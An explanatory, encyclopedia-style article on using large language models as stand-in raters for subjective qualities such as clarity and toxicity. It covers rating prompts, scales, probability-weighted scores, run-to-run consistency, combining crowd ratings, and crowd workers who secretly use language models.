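# Large language models as stand-ins for human raters on subjective criteria

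## What does it mean for a language model to stand in for a human rater?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue or answer text that a user gives it; OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on one. Researchers used to pay people to score qualities that have no answer key, such as how clear an explanation is, how toxic a comment is, or how enjoyable a story is. Since 2023 they have used large language models for this job. A language model whose scores replace human ratings is a proxy rater.

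In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) worked partly with pairs of sentences in which the second may or may not follow from the first. In one pair, the first sentence describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street and facing the camera, and the second describes three people in hoods posing for a picture. The dataset labels the second sentence as following from the first, and a human annotator explained why: "People that are facing a camera are ready to pose for a picture." The rater's job is to score how clear that explanation is, from 1 (unclear) to 7 (very clear).

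Suppose five people rate an explanation 6, 6, 5, 4 and 6. Each number is a crowd rating, a score from a paid and usually non-expert rater recruited through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Their mean, 5.4, is the reference score, the combined human rating against which researchers judge the model. The model then receives the same explanation and question and answers 5, which is 0.4 below the reference score.

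Huang and colleagues first had Mechanical Turk workers rate the explanations, but the workers agreed very little. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.139, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team dropped those ratings and hired graduate students, whom they trained and tested before the rating began. Three students rated each explanation. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, then scored each explanation three times, and the team averaged its scores.

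The prompt is the text that researchers send to the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the item to score. A few-shot prompt also contains a few items that people have already rated, called in-context examples. For the camera explanation, an in-context example might be a muddled explanation of another pair, along with the score of 2 that human raters gave it. The model processes these examples as extra text before it answers, and they don't change anything inside it.

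### Judgement without an answer key

A subjective criterion, such as clarity, is a quality on which competent people can reasonably disagree. Cao, Liu and colleagues point out in *JudgeProfile* (2026) that disagreement alone does not make a criterion subjective. Two raters may disagree about a factual claim because one of them is wrong, and outside evidence can show which one, but no evidence can settle whether an answer is detailed enough or suitably cautious.

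People can agree on what a text is like and still disagree on how good it is, perhaps because they care about different things in it. Cao and colleagues asked seven people to compare pairs of answers, including 21 chosen because language models disagreed about them. Any two raters agreed 92.8% of the time on single attributes, such as which answer was more specific, but only 57.6% of the time on which answer was better overall. The sample is tiny, but the results fit this explanation.

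Rating on a subjective criterion differs from grading against a known answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models do both. As graders, the models received an exam question, another model's answer and the verified correct answer, and had to return "correct" or "incorrect". They were right 96.5% of the time on average. As raters, they scored a sentence's toxicity or sentiment (how positive or negative it is), and the only reference for each score was the combined opinion of ten or fifteen people. Those people agreed less about toxicity (alpha of 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86). A grader that departs from the answer key has made a mistake, but a proxy rater whose score is a point away from the reference score may have made a mistake or may have given the same score as several of the humans.

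Most researchers call both jobs "LLM-as-a-judge". The survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *From Generation to Judgment*, covers models that score one text, rank several or pick the best, for qualities from helpfulness to logical correctness. Results for one job do not carry over to another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites the field's best-known figure, that strong models agree with human preferences in chat more than 80% of the time. Choosing at random between two answers would produce agreement about half the time.

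### Whose rating should the model reproduce?

In the camera example, the model's rating of 5 was closer to the reference score than four of the five people's ratings. Whether that counts as success depends on whom the model is meant to stand in for.

A language model usually stands in for the average rater rather than for a particular person. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) had five Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 3,500 explanations on eight criteria. They took the majority vote as the reference score and compared it with the scores of four models using rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The highest correlation any model reached was 0.93 for whether an explanation contrasts the right answer with the wrong one, but only 0.54 for whether it contains unnecessary information.

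A teacher with a stack of essays may instead want a model that marks as that teacher does, so the target is one particular rater. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025), a certified examiner for the US Advanced Placement exam in Chinese prepared seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to mark emails by 30 students. The in-context examples came either from the exam board's website or from work the examiner had already scored. A model meant to match one rater has to learn that person's habits, including harshness, which averaging over many raters would cancel out.

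The remaining target is the spread of opinion. If half the raters give a joke 1 and the other half give it 7, the mean is 4, a score that nobody chose. A soft label avoids this by recording the share of raters who gave each score. For the camera explanation, that is 60% for a score of 6 and 20% each for 5 and 4. Brassard and colleagues treat such disagreement as possible information about the diversity of human views, and they tested for it by replacing one randomly chosen worker with a model. With the larger models, agreement within the group of five stayed the same or rose on most criteria. This makes the model a plausible member of the group, but a rise in agreement means that the model's scores lean towards the majority and some of the diversity is lost.

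Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?*, tried to imitate a whole group by running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini once for every participant in an earlier experiment. The 34 participants, all bilingual, had chosen the Spanish article *el* or *la* for English nouns in Spanish sentences. Each run was separate, and the prompt described the kind of participant to imitate. For nouns that named a thing and had a feminine Spanish translation, the people chose the matching article 62% of the time and the model chose it 80% of the time. The model got the direction of human choices right but understated how divided people were, choosing the matching article more often than they did in all eight conditions.

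### Why researchers turned to models

Automatic scoring of text is much older than ChatGPT. BLEU and ROUGE, the standard metrics, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text written by a person. This works badly for open-ended writing, as the camera explanation shows. "Someone who looks into the lens usually wants to be photographed" makes the same point as the original but shares only the word "to" with it. Adding "never" before "ready" in the original makes it nonsense but keeps all of its words.

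Automatic metrics often track human judgements of explanations poorly. In *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark of explanations for images, the best metric had a rank correlation of 0.293 with human scores across 3,566 explanations. On one of its datasets, where an explanation can take many forms, the word-overlap metrics BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant correlation with human judgement. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) found in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* that metrics which compare meanings through learned numerical representations of words tracked human judgement better than word-overlap metrics did. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU tracked human votes on grammar fairly well, but not votes on whether an explanation was sufficient or concise, and people approved of a noticeable share of the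 explanations with low BLEU scores.

So anyone who cared about such qualities had to pay people to judge them, until Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, tried using a language model instead. They gave the model the instructions, texts and questions that human evaluators receive, and took the score from its reply. The texts were 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early and much weaker model. Each story was scored from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to its prompt. For comparison, they hired three English teachers. They avoided Mechanical Turk because earlier work had found that its workers could not tell GPT-2's stories from human ones.

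The teachers preferred the human stories on all four qualities. So did ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, while two weaker models showed no clear preference. Chiang and Lee concluded that the better models rate like experts, which overstates the agreement. On likability, the teachers rated the human stories 1.19 points above GPT-2's, while text-davinci-003 rated them only 0.15 points above. Its ranking of individual human-written stories also matched the teachers' only loosely, with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) of 0.38 for relevance and 0.14 for grammar. The experiment showed that a model could tell a good group of stories from a bad one, but it gave much weaker support for trusting the score of any single story.

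Using a model instead of human raters saves money and time. Chiang and Lee paid US$140 for one teacher to rate 200 stories, and under US$5 for the best of their paid models to do the same. Recruiting the teachers and collecting their ratings took over a week, while the model took a few hours. Other teams report similar savings. In Huang and colleagues' study, people cost US$450 and a model US$2. In Ferrazzo's, each simulated participant took about 72 seconds, compared with an estimated 25 minutes for a real one. Using a model also spares people from reading violent or hateful material.

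Chiang and Lee put repeatability first among the advantages. A second team can rarely hire the same raters, and returning raters have already seen the task. The teachers also said they needed some time to settle into the scale, so they may have judged the early stories by a different standard from the later ones. A model can score each story without being influenced by the ones before it. Anyone who knows the model's version and settings can, in principle, run it again, but the provider may update or withdraw it. Repeatable scores can also be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

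### The models of 2023 and of 2026

Other groups soon repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the freely downloadable Llama 2. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the model's judgements against people's.

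Researchers still use Chiang and Lee's method, but the models have changed. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), a study of metaphors, gave GPT models the human participants' instructions almost unchanged. Findings about GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 now describe systems that few people would choose. Most models used as raters in 2026 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at some length before they answer. The ten in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study include GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as well as models that researchers can run on their own machines, such as gpt-oss 120b.

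Many users choose cheaper tiers of language model because of price. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as raters with decision models, a newer kind of system that writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Examples include TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Jev made about 5,000 judgements for about six cents, and the language models cost between 29 and 325 times as much. If Jev gives a probability of 60% to a score of 6, that is its confidence in the answer, which need not match the share of people who would give it, even though the output looks like a soft label.

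### Five steps from human ratings to a measure of agreement

Whatever the model, a comparison with human raters follows much the same course. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test of toxicity ratings shows each step.

1. Collect human ratings. Fifteen people from Prolific rated each of 600 sentences from 1 to 7, and their mean became the reference score. The researchers reserved 79 sentences as a source of in-context examples and kept the other 521 for the test.
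2. Write the prompt. They wrote a bare instruction, a fuller one with three in-context examples, and a long one with more examples and a description of what the points on the scale mean.
3. Let the model score the items. Each model gave every test sentence a number, under each prompt and on four different scales, among them 1 to 7 and 0 to 100.
4. Put all the scores on one scale. A 50 out of 100 becomes a 4 on the scale from 1 to 7.
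5. Measure agreement on held-out items, meaning the 521 sentences whose human scores never appeared in a prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report the bias, which is the average difference between model and reference score with its sign kept, and the mean absolute error, which ignores the sign. They need both, because a model that scores one sentence a point too high and the next a point too low has a bias of zero and a mean absolute error of one.

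## How is a model asked for a rating?

A rating prompt takes the place of the instruction sheet that a human rater reads before starting work. For the camera explanation, a short but complete prompt could read:

```
Rate how clearly an explanation shows why sentence B follows
from sentence A.

Clarity means that a reader can see the link between A and B
after one reading. Ignore spelling and length.

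1 = makes no sense
2 = the reader has to guess at the link
3 = the link is there but hard to find
4 = partly clear, partly confusing
5 = mostly clear, with one vague step
6 = clear, with slightly awkward wording
7 = very clear at first reading

Rated example
A: A woman slices bread in a kitchen.
B: A woman prepares food.
Explanation: It is bread so the kitchen is what she has it for.
Score: 2

Explanation to rate
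A: Three young men in hoods stand in a quiet street and face
the camera.
B: Three people in hoods pose for a picture.
Explanation: People that are facing a camera are ready to pose
for a picture.

Answer with one whole number from 1 to 7 and nothing else.
```

The first sentence states the task. The next two define the criterion, including what the model should ignore. The numbered lines describe each point on the scale, and researchers call these descriptions anchors. In-context examples go next. The item to rate follows and is the only part that changes between calls. The last line specifies the output format so that a program can find the score in the reply. Many researchers ask instead for JSON, a data format in which the number follows a label such as "score".

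The model and the human raters should answer the same question, but their instructions can differ slightly. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity test, the people read a description of all seven points on the scale, but the middle-length prompt for the models described only the two ends. The people's description of a 7 included anything that many readers would probably find offensive, while the prompt defined it as explicit hate speech, dehumanisation or a direct attack. A model that followed this prompt exactly could score a merely offensive sentence lower than the people did, which would count as the model's error in the comparison.

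### From the reply to a number

A language model produces text in small units called tokens. Before each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token. After the prompt above, nearly all the probability should fall on the numbers 1 to 7. Suppose the model gives 10% to a score of 4, 45% to 5, 35% to 6 and 10% to 7.

The simplest method is to take a single answer from the model. A setting called temperature controls how random that answer is. At a temperature of zero, the model always returns the most likely score. At a temperature of 1, it draws a score according to the probabilities. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 45% to a score of 5 and 35% to a score of 6, it always answers 5 at a temperature of zero, but answers 6 in 35% of runs at a temperature of 1.

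Researchers can also ask the model several times and average the answers. Five runs might return 5, 6, 5, 4 and 6, with a mean of 5.2, and another five might have a mean of 5.6. The mean depends less on luck with more runs, but each run costs money.

A probability-weighted score avoids the luck altogether. It multiplies each possible score *s* by its probability *p*(*s*) and adds up the results:

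score = Σ *s* × *p*(*s*) = (4 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.45) + (6 × 0.35) + (7 × 0.10) = 5.45

The reference score for the camera explanation was 5.4, so the weighted score would be off by 0.05 and the most likely answer would be off by 0.4. If the model also gives some probability to words, such as the start of a polite sentence, the researcher has to divide the weighted score by the total probability of the seven numbers, or it will be too low.

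*G-Eval* (2023), a method for scoring generated text with GPT-4, made this kind of score well known. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that G-Eval sampled GPT-4's answer 20 times at a temperature of 1 and used those answers to weight the scores. If each score's weight is its share of the 20 answers, the result equals the average of the answers.

*TrustJudge* (2025) formally describes the information lost by keeping only the most likely score. For a second explanation, the model might give a probability of 10% to a score of 3, 35% to 4, 50% to 5 and 5% to 6. The two explanations would then tie with a most likely score of 5, although the second's weighted score is 4.5, almost a point below the first's.

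### How much repeated ratings differ

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had each of 12 models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, scoring every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent models, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time. Others, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama, did so 40–50% of the time. Researchers can run all 12 models on their own machines, so the figures don't describe the large commercial models of 2026.

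Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times each with identical prompts and measured how consistent each model's ratings were across runs. When the models judged which of two chatbots did better in a conversation, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. The most consistent model, Qwen3 32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Consistency also depended on the criterion. Two of the models were consistent when they scored the coherence of summaries, but all three were erratic on fluency.

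Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers far more repeatable, but not more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this by asking three models whether a summary contradicts its source, a yes-or-no question. For each model, the majority verdict of three runs was right more often than a single run or the zero-temperature answer. The gain over a single run was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, which is modest for three times as many runs.

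Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation, but it can't remove a consistent bias, such as scoring every explanation a point too high. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which averages three scores from each of two small models, therefore measures repeatability separately from agreement with people.

Whether to weight scores by probability depends on what the scores are for. Girrbach and colleagues found that plain scores bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. On a scale from 1 to 5, one Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the better of two responses higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both the same score in 42.5%. Weighting breaks such ties, and it raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B at picking the better response from 76% to 80%.

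Weighting made little difference, however, to how well the models' scores matched human ones. Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted scores with plain scores on a ten-point scale, using two sets of human-rated responses and three models for which weighting worked properly. Weighted scores correlated better with the human ratings in only two of the six comparisons. The method failed with two other models. Qwen3 14B's weighted scores were much worse than its plain ones, and Prometheus, a model trained specifically to rate text, did not follow the prompt and produced no usable weighted scores.

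Other teams report better results. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring from the whole distribution usually beat taking one answer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean of the distribution consistently beat the most likely score. The advantage shrank when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because most of the probability was then on one score. Most raters in 2026 are reasoning models, so weighting probably helps them less. Repeated runs may still help, since each run's reasoning can lead to a different score.

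### Ten models, three prompts and four scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study from October 2026 is the broadest test of these choices on current models. It combined ten reasoning models with three levels of prompt detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), which makes 120 designs for each criterion. In each design, the model rated 501 sentences for sentiment or 521 for toxicity. Another model, Grok 4.1, wrote the sentences, and the researchers left out the most toxic ones to protect the human raters. The reference scores were the Prolific ratings described earlier, with ten per sentence for sentiment (alpha of 0.86) and fifteen for toxicity (0.68).

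The designs had little bias, averaging 0.11 points on the scale from 1 to 7, ignoring direction. Only 7% of designs had a bias of more than 0.3 points. The mean absolute error, in which errors can't cancel out, was larger, at 0.49 points (0.37 for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity).

A tool can have a small bias and still have a large mean absolute error. Among the study's older tools, TextBlob, which scores sentiment from word lists and rules, had a bias of 0.02, smaller than the average language model's. Its mean absolute error was 1.46, about four times as large as the language models'. For toxicity, the best older classifier, Google's Perspective API, had an error of 0.97.

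The −3 to 3 scale caused the most problems. Models that used it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that models treat 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. A harmless sentence should get −3, but if a model gives it a neutral 0, the score converts to 4 out of 7. The scale did not cause this problem for sentiment, which does have a neutral midpoint. The largest bias in the study, 0.76 points, came from Claude Sonnet 5 with this scale and the most minimal prompt.

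Changing the rating scale while keeping the model, prompt and sentences the same shifted the average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points. Excluding the −3 to 3 scale, the largest shift was 0.29.

The finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, had a mean absolute error of 0.44, compared with 0.55 for the two seven-point scales. Rounding may explain part of the difference. The reference scores are averages such as 5.4, which a model limited to whole numbers will miss by at least 0.4.

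In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, more detailed prompts made almost no difference to sentiment ratings. For toxicity, the mean absolute error fell from 0.68 with the barest prompt to 0.50 with the longest. It is unclear which part of the prompt was responsible, because the longer prompts changed the instructions and examples together, and the longest also added scoring principles and a reasoning procedure. Vaugrante and Hagendorff still recommend minimal prompts as a general rule, but their toxicity results are a good reason not to follow that advice for the more subjective criteria.

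No model was reliably the best. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five different models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. The models performed so similarly that small changes could reorder them; their average errors for sentiment all lay between 0.34 and 0.41 points. A ranking of proxy raters from a single prompt and scale is therefore weak evidence of which model is better. Each model's tendency to rate too high or too low stayed fairly stable, which is one reason to average the ratings of several models.

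### Is a scale from 0 to 5 better?

Another study, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026), seems to favour a different scale. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items from six datasets on all three scales tested, which ran from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The team measured agreement between the students' average and the models' average with the intraclass correlation coefficient. It is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, and it falls when they order the items differently or when one set is consistently higher.

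Agreement was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The gap between the first two is small for 150 items. The 0 to 5 scale had the highest agreement on four of the six datasets, while 0 to 10 had the highest on open-ended chat answers.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected human ratings once, on a scale from 1 to 7, and converted the models' scores to match. Li, Zhao and colleagues instead had people rate everything again on each scale, about a week or more apart, so the human scores could change too. The six men in the group agreed with one another less on the scale from 0 to 10 (0.836) than on the scale from 0 to 5 (0.904). Some of the weakness of the 0 to 10 scale may therefore come from the human ratings rather than the models.

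Li, Zhao and colleagues also let models answer with fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5, so their result is not evidence that a scale with only a few points works better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff required whole numbers on the seven-point scales, which put those scales at a disadvantage. Another difference is that one team used reasoning models and the other turned off extended reasoning.

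Both studies found that a 0 to 100 scale works reasonably well and that the effect of the scale depends on the task. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's scores on one scale with its scores on the others. Agreement was about 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chat answers, so changing the scale on the vaguer task did more than convert the scores to new units. Liu and colleagues found that no range of scores was consistently best across models and datasets. The safest choice is probably to use the human raters' scale, allow fractions if the reference scores are averages, and test the scale on some human-rated items before the full run.

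### How much instruction helps

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested three prompts without rated examples on eight datasets with human ratings. This separated the effect of instructions from that of examples, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not do. The first prompt asked only for the quality of a response. The second named the criterion, such as "logicality". The third also defined the criterion and described each score. For logicality, a story full of absurdities should get 1 and one that fully obeys common sense should get 5. The table shows the correlation between each model's scores and human ratings, averaged over all criteria.

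| Model | Quality only | Criterion named | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

For the GPT models, naming the criterion brought nearly all of the benefit. The smallest Llama gained more from the full description than from the name. The benefit of the full description also varied by task. On the two sets of stories, where people had rated qualities such as surprise and empathy, it raised the average correlation by 0.06 to 0.07 over the name alone, but on summaries of news articles it added less than 0.01. A plausible reason is that a criterion for summaries such as "fluency" means much the same to everyone, while a model needs to be told what counts as a surprising story in a particular dataset.

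Murugadoss and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, without asking for a rating. For the news summaries, perplexity tracked human ratings slightly better than the scores models gave with full instructions (0.408 against 0.376, averaged over models). This suggests that the models did not rely on the instructions alone when rating. Some of their apparent skill at rating prose may just come from giving higher scores to text that resembles their training data.

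Reference scales seem to help people as much as models. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for the Assessment of Subjective Qualities* (Ranade, 2025), a master's-level study at MIT, had people and models rate the formality of texts with and without a reference scale. Both did significantly better with one, although the models still tended to judge texts as more formal than people did. When raters disagree about what a 4 means, describing the scale can improve the human reference scores as well as the model's.

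Beyond a clear description, extra machinery has mostly failed to pay off. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading:

- A single rubric puts the task, the scale and the response into one prompt.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- The list-of-items method checks each required element in a separate call and adds up the results.
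- Criteria decomposition splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to search for the wording with the lowest error on artificial examples.

They tested these methods with five models, none of them a reasoning model, on student essays, biology answers, records of an AI agent ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The reference scores came from experts rather than crowd raters. The single rubric did best overall. The report's headline figure is that it cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline graders, but those graders also used a single rubric and ran on weaker models, so the improvement comes from the better models rather than the method.

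The single rubric still does well when methods are compared within the same model, which is fairer. On the essays, the task closest to a subjective criterion, GPT-4o's average error was 11.9% of the scale with a single rubric, 12.5% with metaprompting, 15.5% with decomposition and 33.3% with the optimised prompt. With GPT-4.1, metaprompting had a slightly lower error than the single rubric, at 13.1% against 13.4%. Dev and colleagues think the optimised prompt did poorly because the optimiser fitted its prompts too closely to the artificial examples, which did not resemble the real essays. In their small pilot with three administrative assistants, GPT-4.1 with the single rubric came about 3 percentage points closer to the experts' essay scores than the assistants did.

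Smaller models were the main exception. On the biology answers, which had to contain up to 22 elements, checking one element at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. The two larger GPT models did slightly better with all the elements in one prompt.

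## How are crowd ratings combined and put on the model's scale?

A reference score summarises several people's ratings, so its quality depends on who those people are, how many rated each item, and how researchers combined their answers. The model may also have used a different scale, or given higher ratings on the same scale. Researchers have to account for both the quality of the reference score and these differences in scale use before they can say how far the model's ratings are from people's.

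### Finding raters and checking them

Most crowd ratings come from online platforms, where researchers can select workers by country, language or approval rate (the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted). Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 53 had used Prolific and 47 had used Amazon Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), but many of the datasets that researchers use to test models still consist of its workers' ratings.

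A high approval rate doesn't show that someone understands a new task, so researchers usually add a test. For factual tasks, they can include questions with known answers. Subjective criteria have no such answers, but researchers can use items on which nearly everyone agrees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) did this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, where annotators labelled excerpts from community conversations in New York with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. In a pilot, 15 people labelled 19 excerpts, and the team kept four excerpt-label pairs on which 13 or 14 of them agreed. Each annotator in the main study then saw two of these pairs among about 20 ordinary excerpts. Annotators failed 11.6% of the checks.

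Velutharambath and colleagues trace the popularity of crowd ratings to 2008 work by Snow and colleagues, which showed that the combined judgements of non-experts can match those of experts on language tasks. A single crowd rating may not match an expert's. The standard error measures the uncertainty of a mean rating. It is the standard deviation of the ratings (a measure of their spread) divided by the square root of the number of raters, so it tends to fall as more people rate an item. For the camera explanation, which five people rated 6, 6, 5, 4 and 6, the standard deviation is 0.89 and the standard error is 0.89 / √5 = 0.4.

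The model's score of 5 was also 0.4 below the mean, so its error could come from which five people happened to rate the explanation. Fifteen raters with the same spread would reduce the standard error to 0.23. Studies with three or five raters per item can still measure a model's average error over hundreds of items, because much of this noise cancels out, but they provide little information about any single item.

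### Mean, majority vote or soft label

Three of the five people rated the camera explanation 6, so its majority vote is 6, while its mean is 5.4. Both summaries leave out how much people disagreed. Ratings of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 also have a mean of 5.4, although they are more spread out and no score has a majority. An explanation that all five people rated 6 would also have a majority vote of 6, even though two people rated the camera explanation lower.

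A soft label keeps these differences, but it needs more raters to be reliable. With five raters, the share choosing each score changes in steps of 20 percentage points, and the standard error of a 60% share is about 22 points. A researcher who wants a model to reproduce the spread of opinion therefore needs more ratings than one who only wants the average.

Majority votes suit categories better than scales. Schroeder and colleagues assigned a theme to an excerpt when at least three of five annotators chose it. Themes such as "vaccine hesitancy" and "health education" can't be averaged. On a seven-point scale, a majority vote ignores that 5 is closer to 6 than 1 is, and often no rating has a majority.

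Some researchers give reliable raters more weight. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method estimates each rater's error rate from the pattern of agreement among raters, without an answer key. This works well when there is a right answer that careless people miss. On a subjective criterion, it can give someone with a sincere but unusual view the same low weight as someone who clicks at random.

### Crowd workers who use language models

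All of these methods assume that the ratings come from people, which became doubtful within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise scientific abstracts and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports a similar task given to 161 people on Prolific four to six weeks later, and estimates that about a third used one.

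More recent estimates for Prolific are lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 participants in three studies from May to July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite the researchers' steps to deter this. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using a model. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%.

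The fall in language model use on Prolific from a third to 8 or 9% may not be real. Summarising an abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a model, so people are more likely to copy from a model for that task than for a short survey. The summarisation studies also measured use differently, relying mainly on a program that classified the finished text. Velutharambath and colleagues cite another study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. All of these figures predate the spread of AI agents that can operate a browser and fill in a whole survey, including the ratings. Xu and Malkin found no participant using one in the summer of 2025.

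More importantly for proxy raters, every estimate concerns written answers. Workers can click on a 5 without pasting anything, so nobody knows how many crowd ratings come from a model. Xu and Malkin have some indirect evidence. The participants they flagged gave significantly different answers to six of nine multiple-choice questions about opinions and experiences. For example, they said they were more comfortable with drones filming them in their bedrooms. But only 67.4% of them passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others, and all the chatbots Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. This suggests that many of the flagged participants used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest without reading.

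Copying the model's ratings makes the model look closer to human raters than it is, while careless clicking makes it look further away. Suppose that people would rate a text 4 on average and the model rates it 5, one point too high. If one of five raters copies the model's score, the expected reference score rises to 4.2 and the model's apparent error falls to 0.8. In general, if a share *c* of the raters copy the model, its apparent error is (1 − *c*) times the true one. The one-point error would shrink to 0.92 points if 8% of raters copied and to 0.16 points if 83.7% did. The 83.7% case assumes that people copied ratings as often as they copied text and used the model under test. Careless clicking adds noise to the reference scores, which lowers the model's measured agreement with them.

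Noisy human ratings can also make the model look better than it is. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that a model may beat human raters only because the researchers chose weak ones, and recommends always reporting how well the raters agree. By that standard, Huang and colleagues were right to discard their Mechanical Turk ratings, which had an alpha of 0.139, rather than use them to show that GPT-3.5 could compete with human raters.

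Schroeder and colleagues had 410 annotators label conversation excerpts, some unaided and others with labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The annotators followed the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed, and the models appeared to perform significantly better when judged against these labels. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. The failure rate on the understanding checks did not change significantly, so those checks would not have revealed the problem.

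#### Can researchers detect or prevent it?

Programs that detect machine-written text don't work on ratings, because a single number has no writing style. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for agreement between workers that can't be explained by a model's labels. The researcher has a model label the items, then takes only those with the same label, such as all the comments labeled toxic. Honest raters will still find some of these comments harmless, and will tend to pick the same ones. A worker's score is how often they agree with a colleague about the same comment, minus how often the two workers' answers match on different comments. A worker who copies the model calls every comment in the group toxic, so the two rates are equal and the score is about zero.

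In tests with two subjective datasets, five language models and simulated cheaters, this method was more robust than the alternatives. It depends on the researcher's model resembling the one that workers use. It can also miss people who think about each item and then combine their own judgement with the model's answer, which may be how many people use these tools.

Preventive measures somewhat reduce crowd workers' use of language models. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* found that asking workers directly not to use a model and showing them the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question. They recommend recording keystrokes and including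 open-ended attention checks. A rating study could do this by asking raters to explain some of their scores in a sentence.

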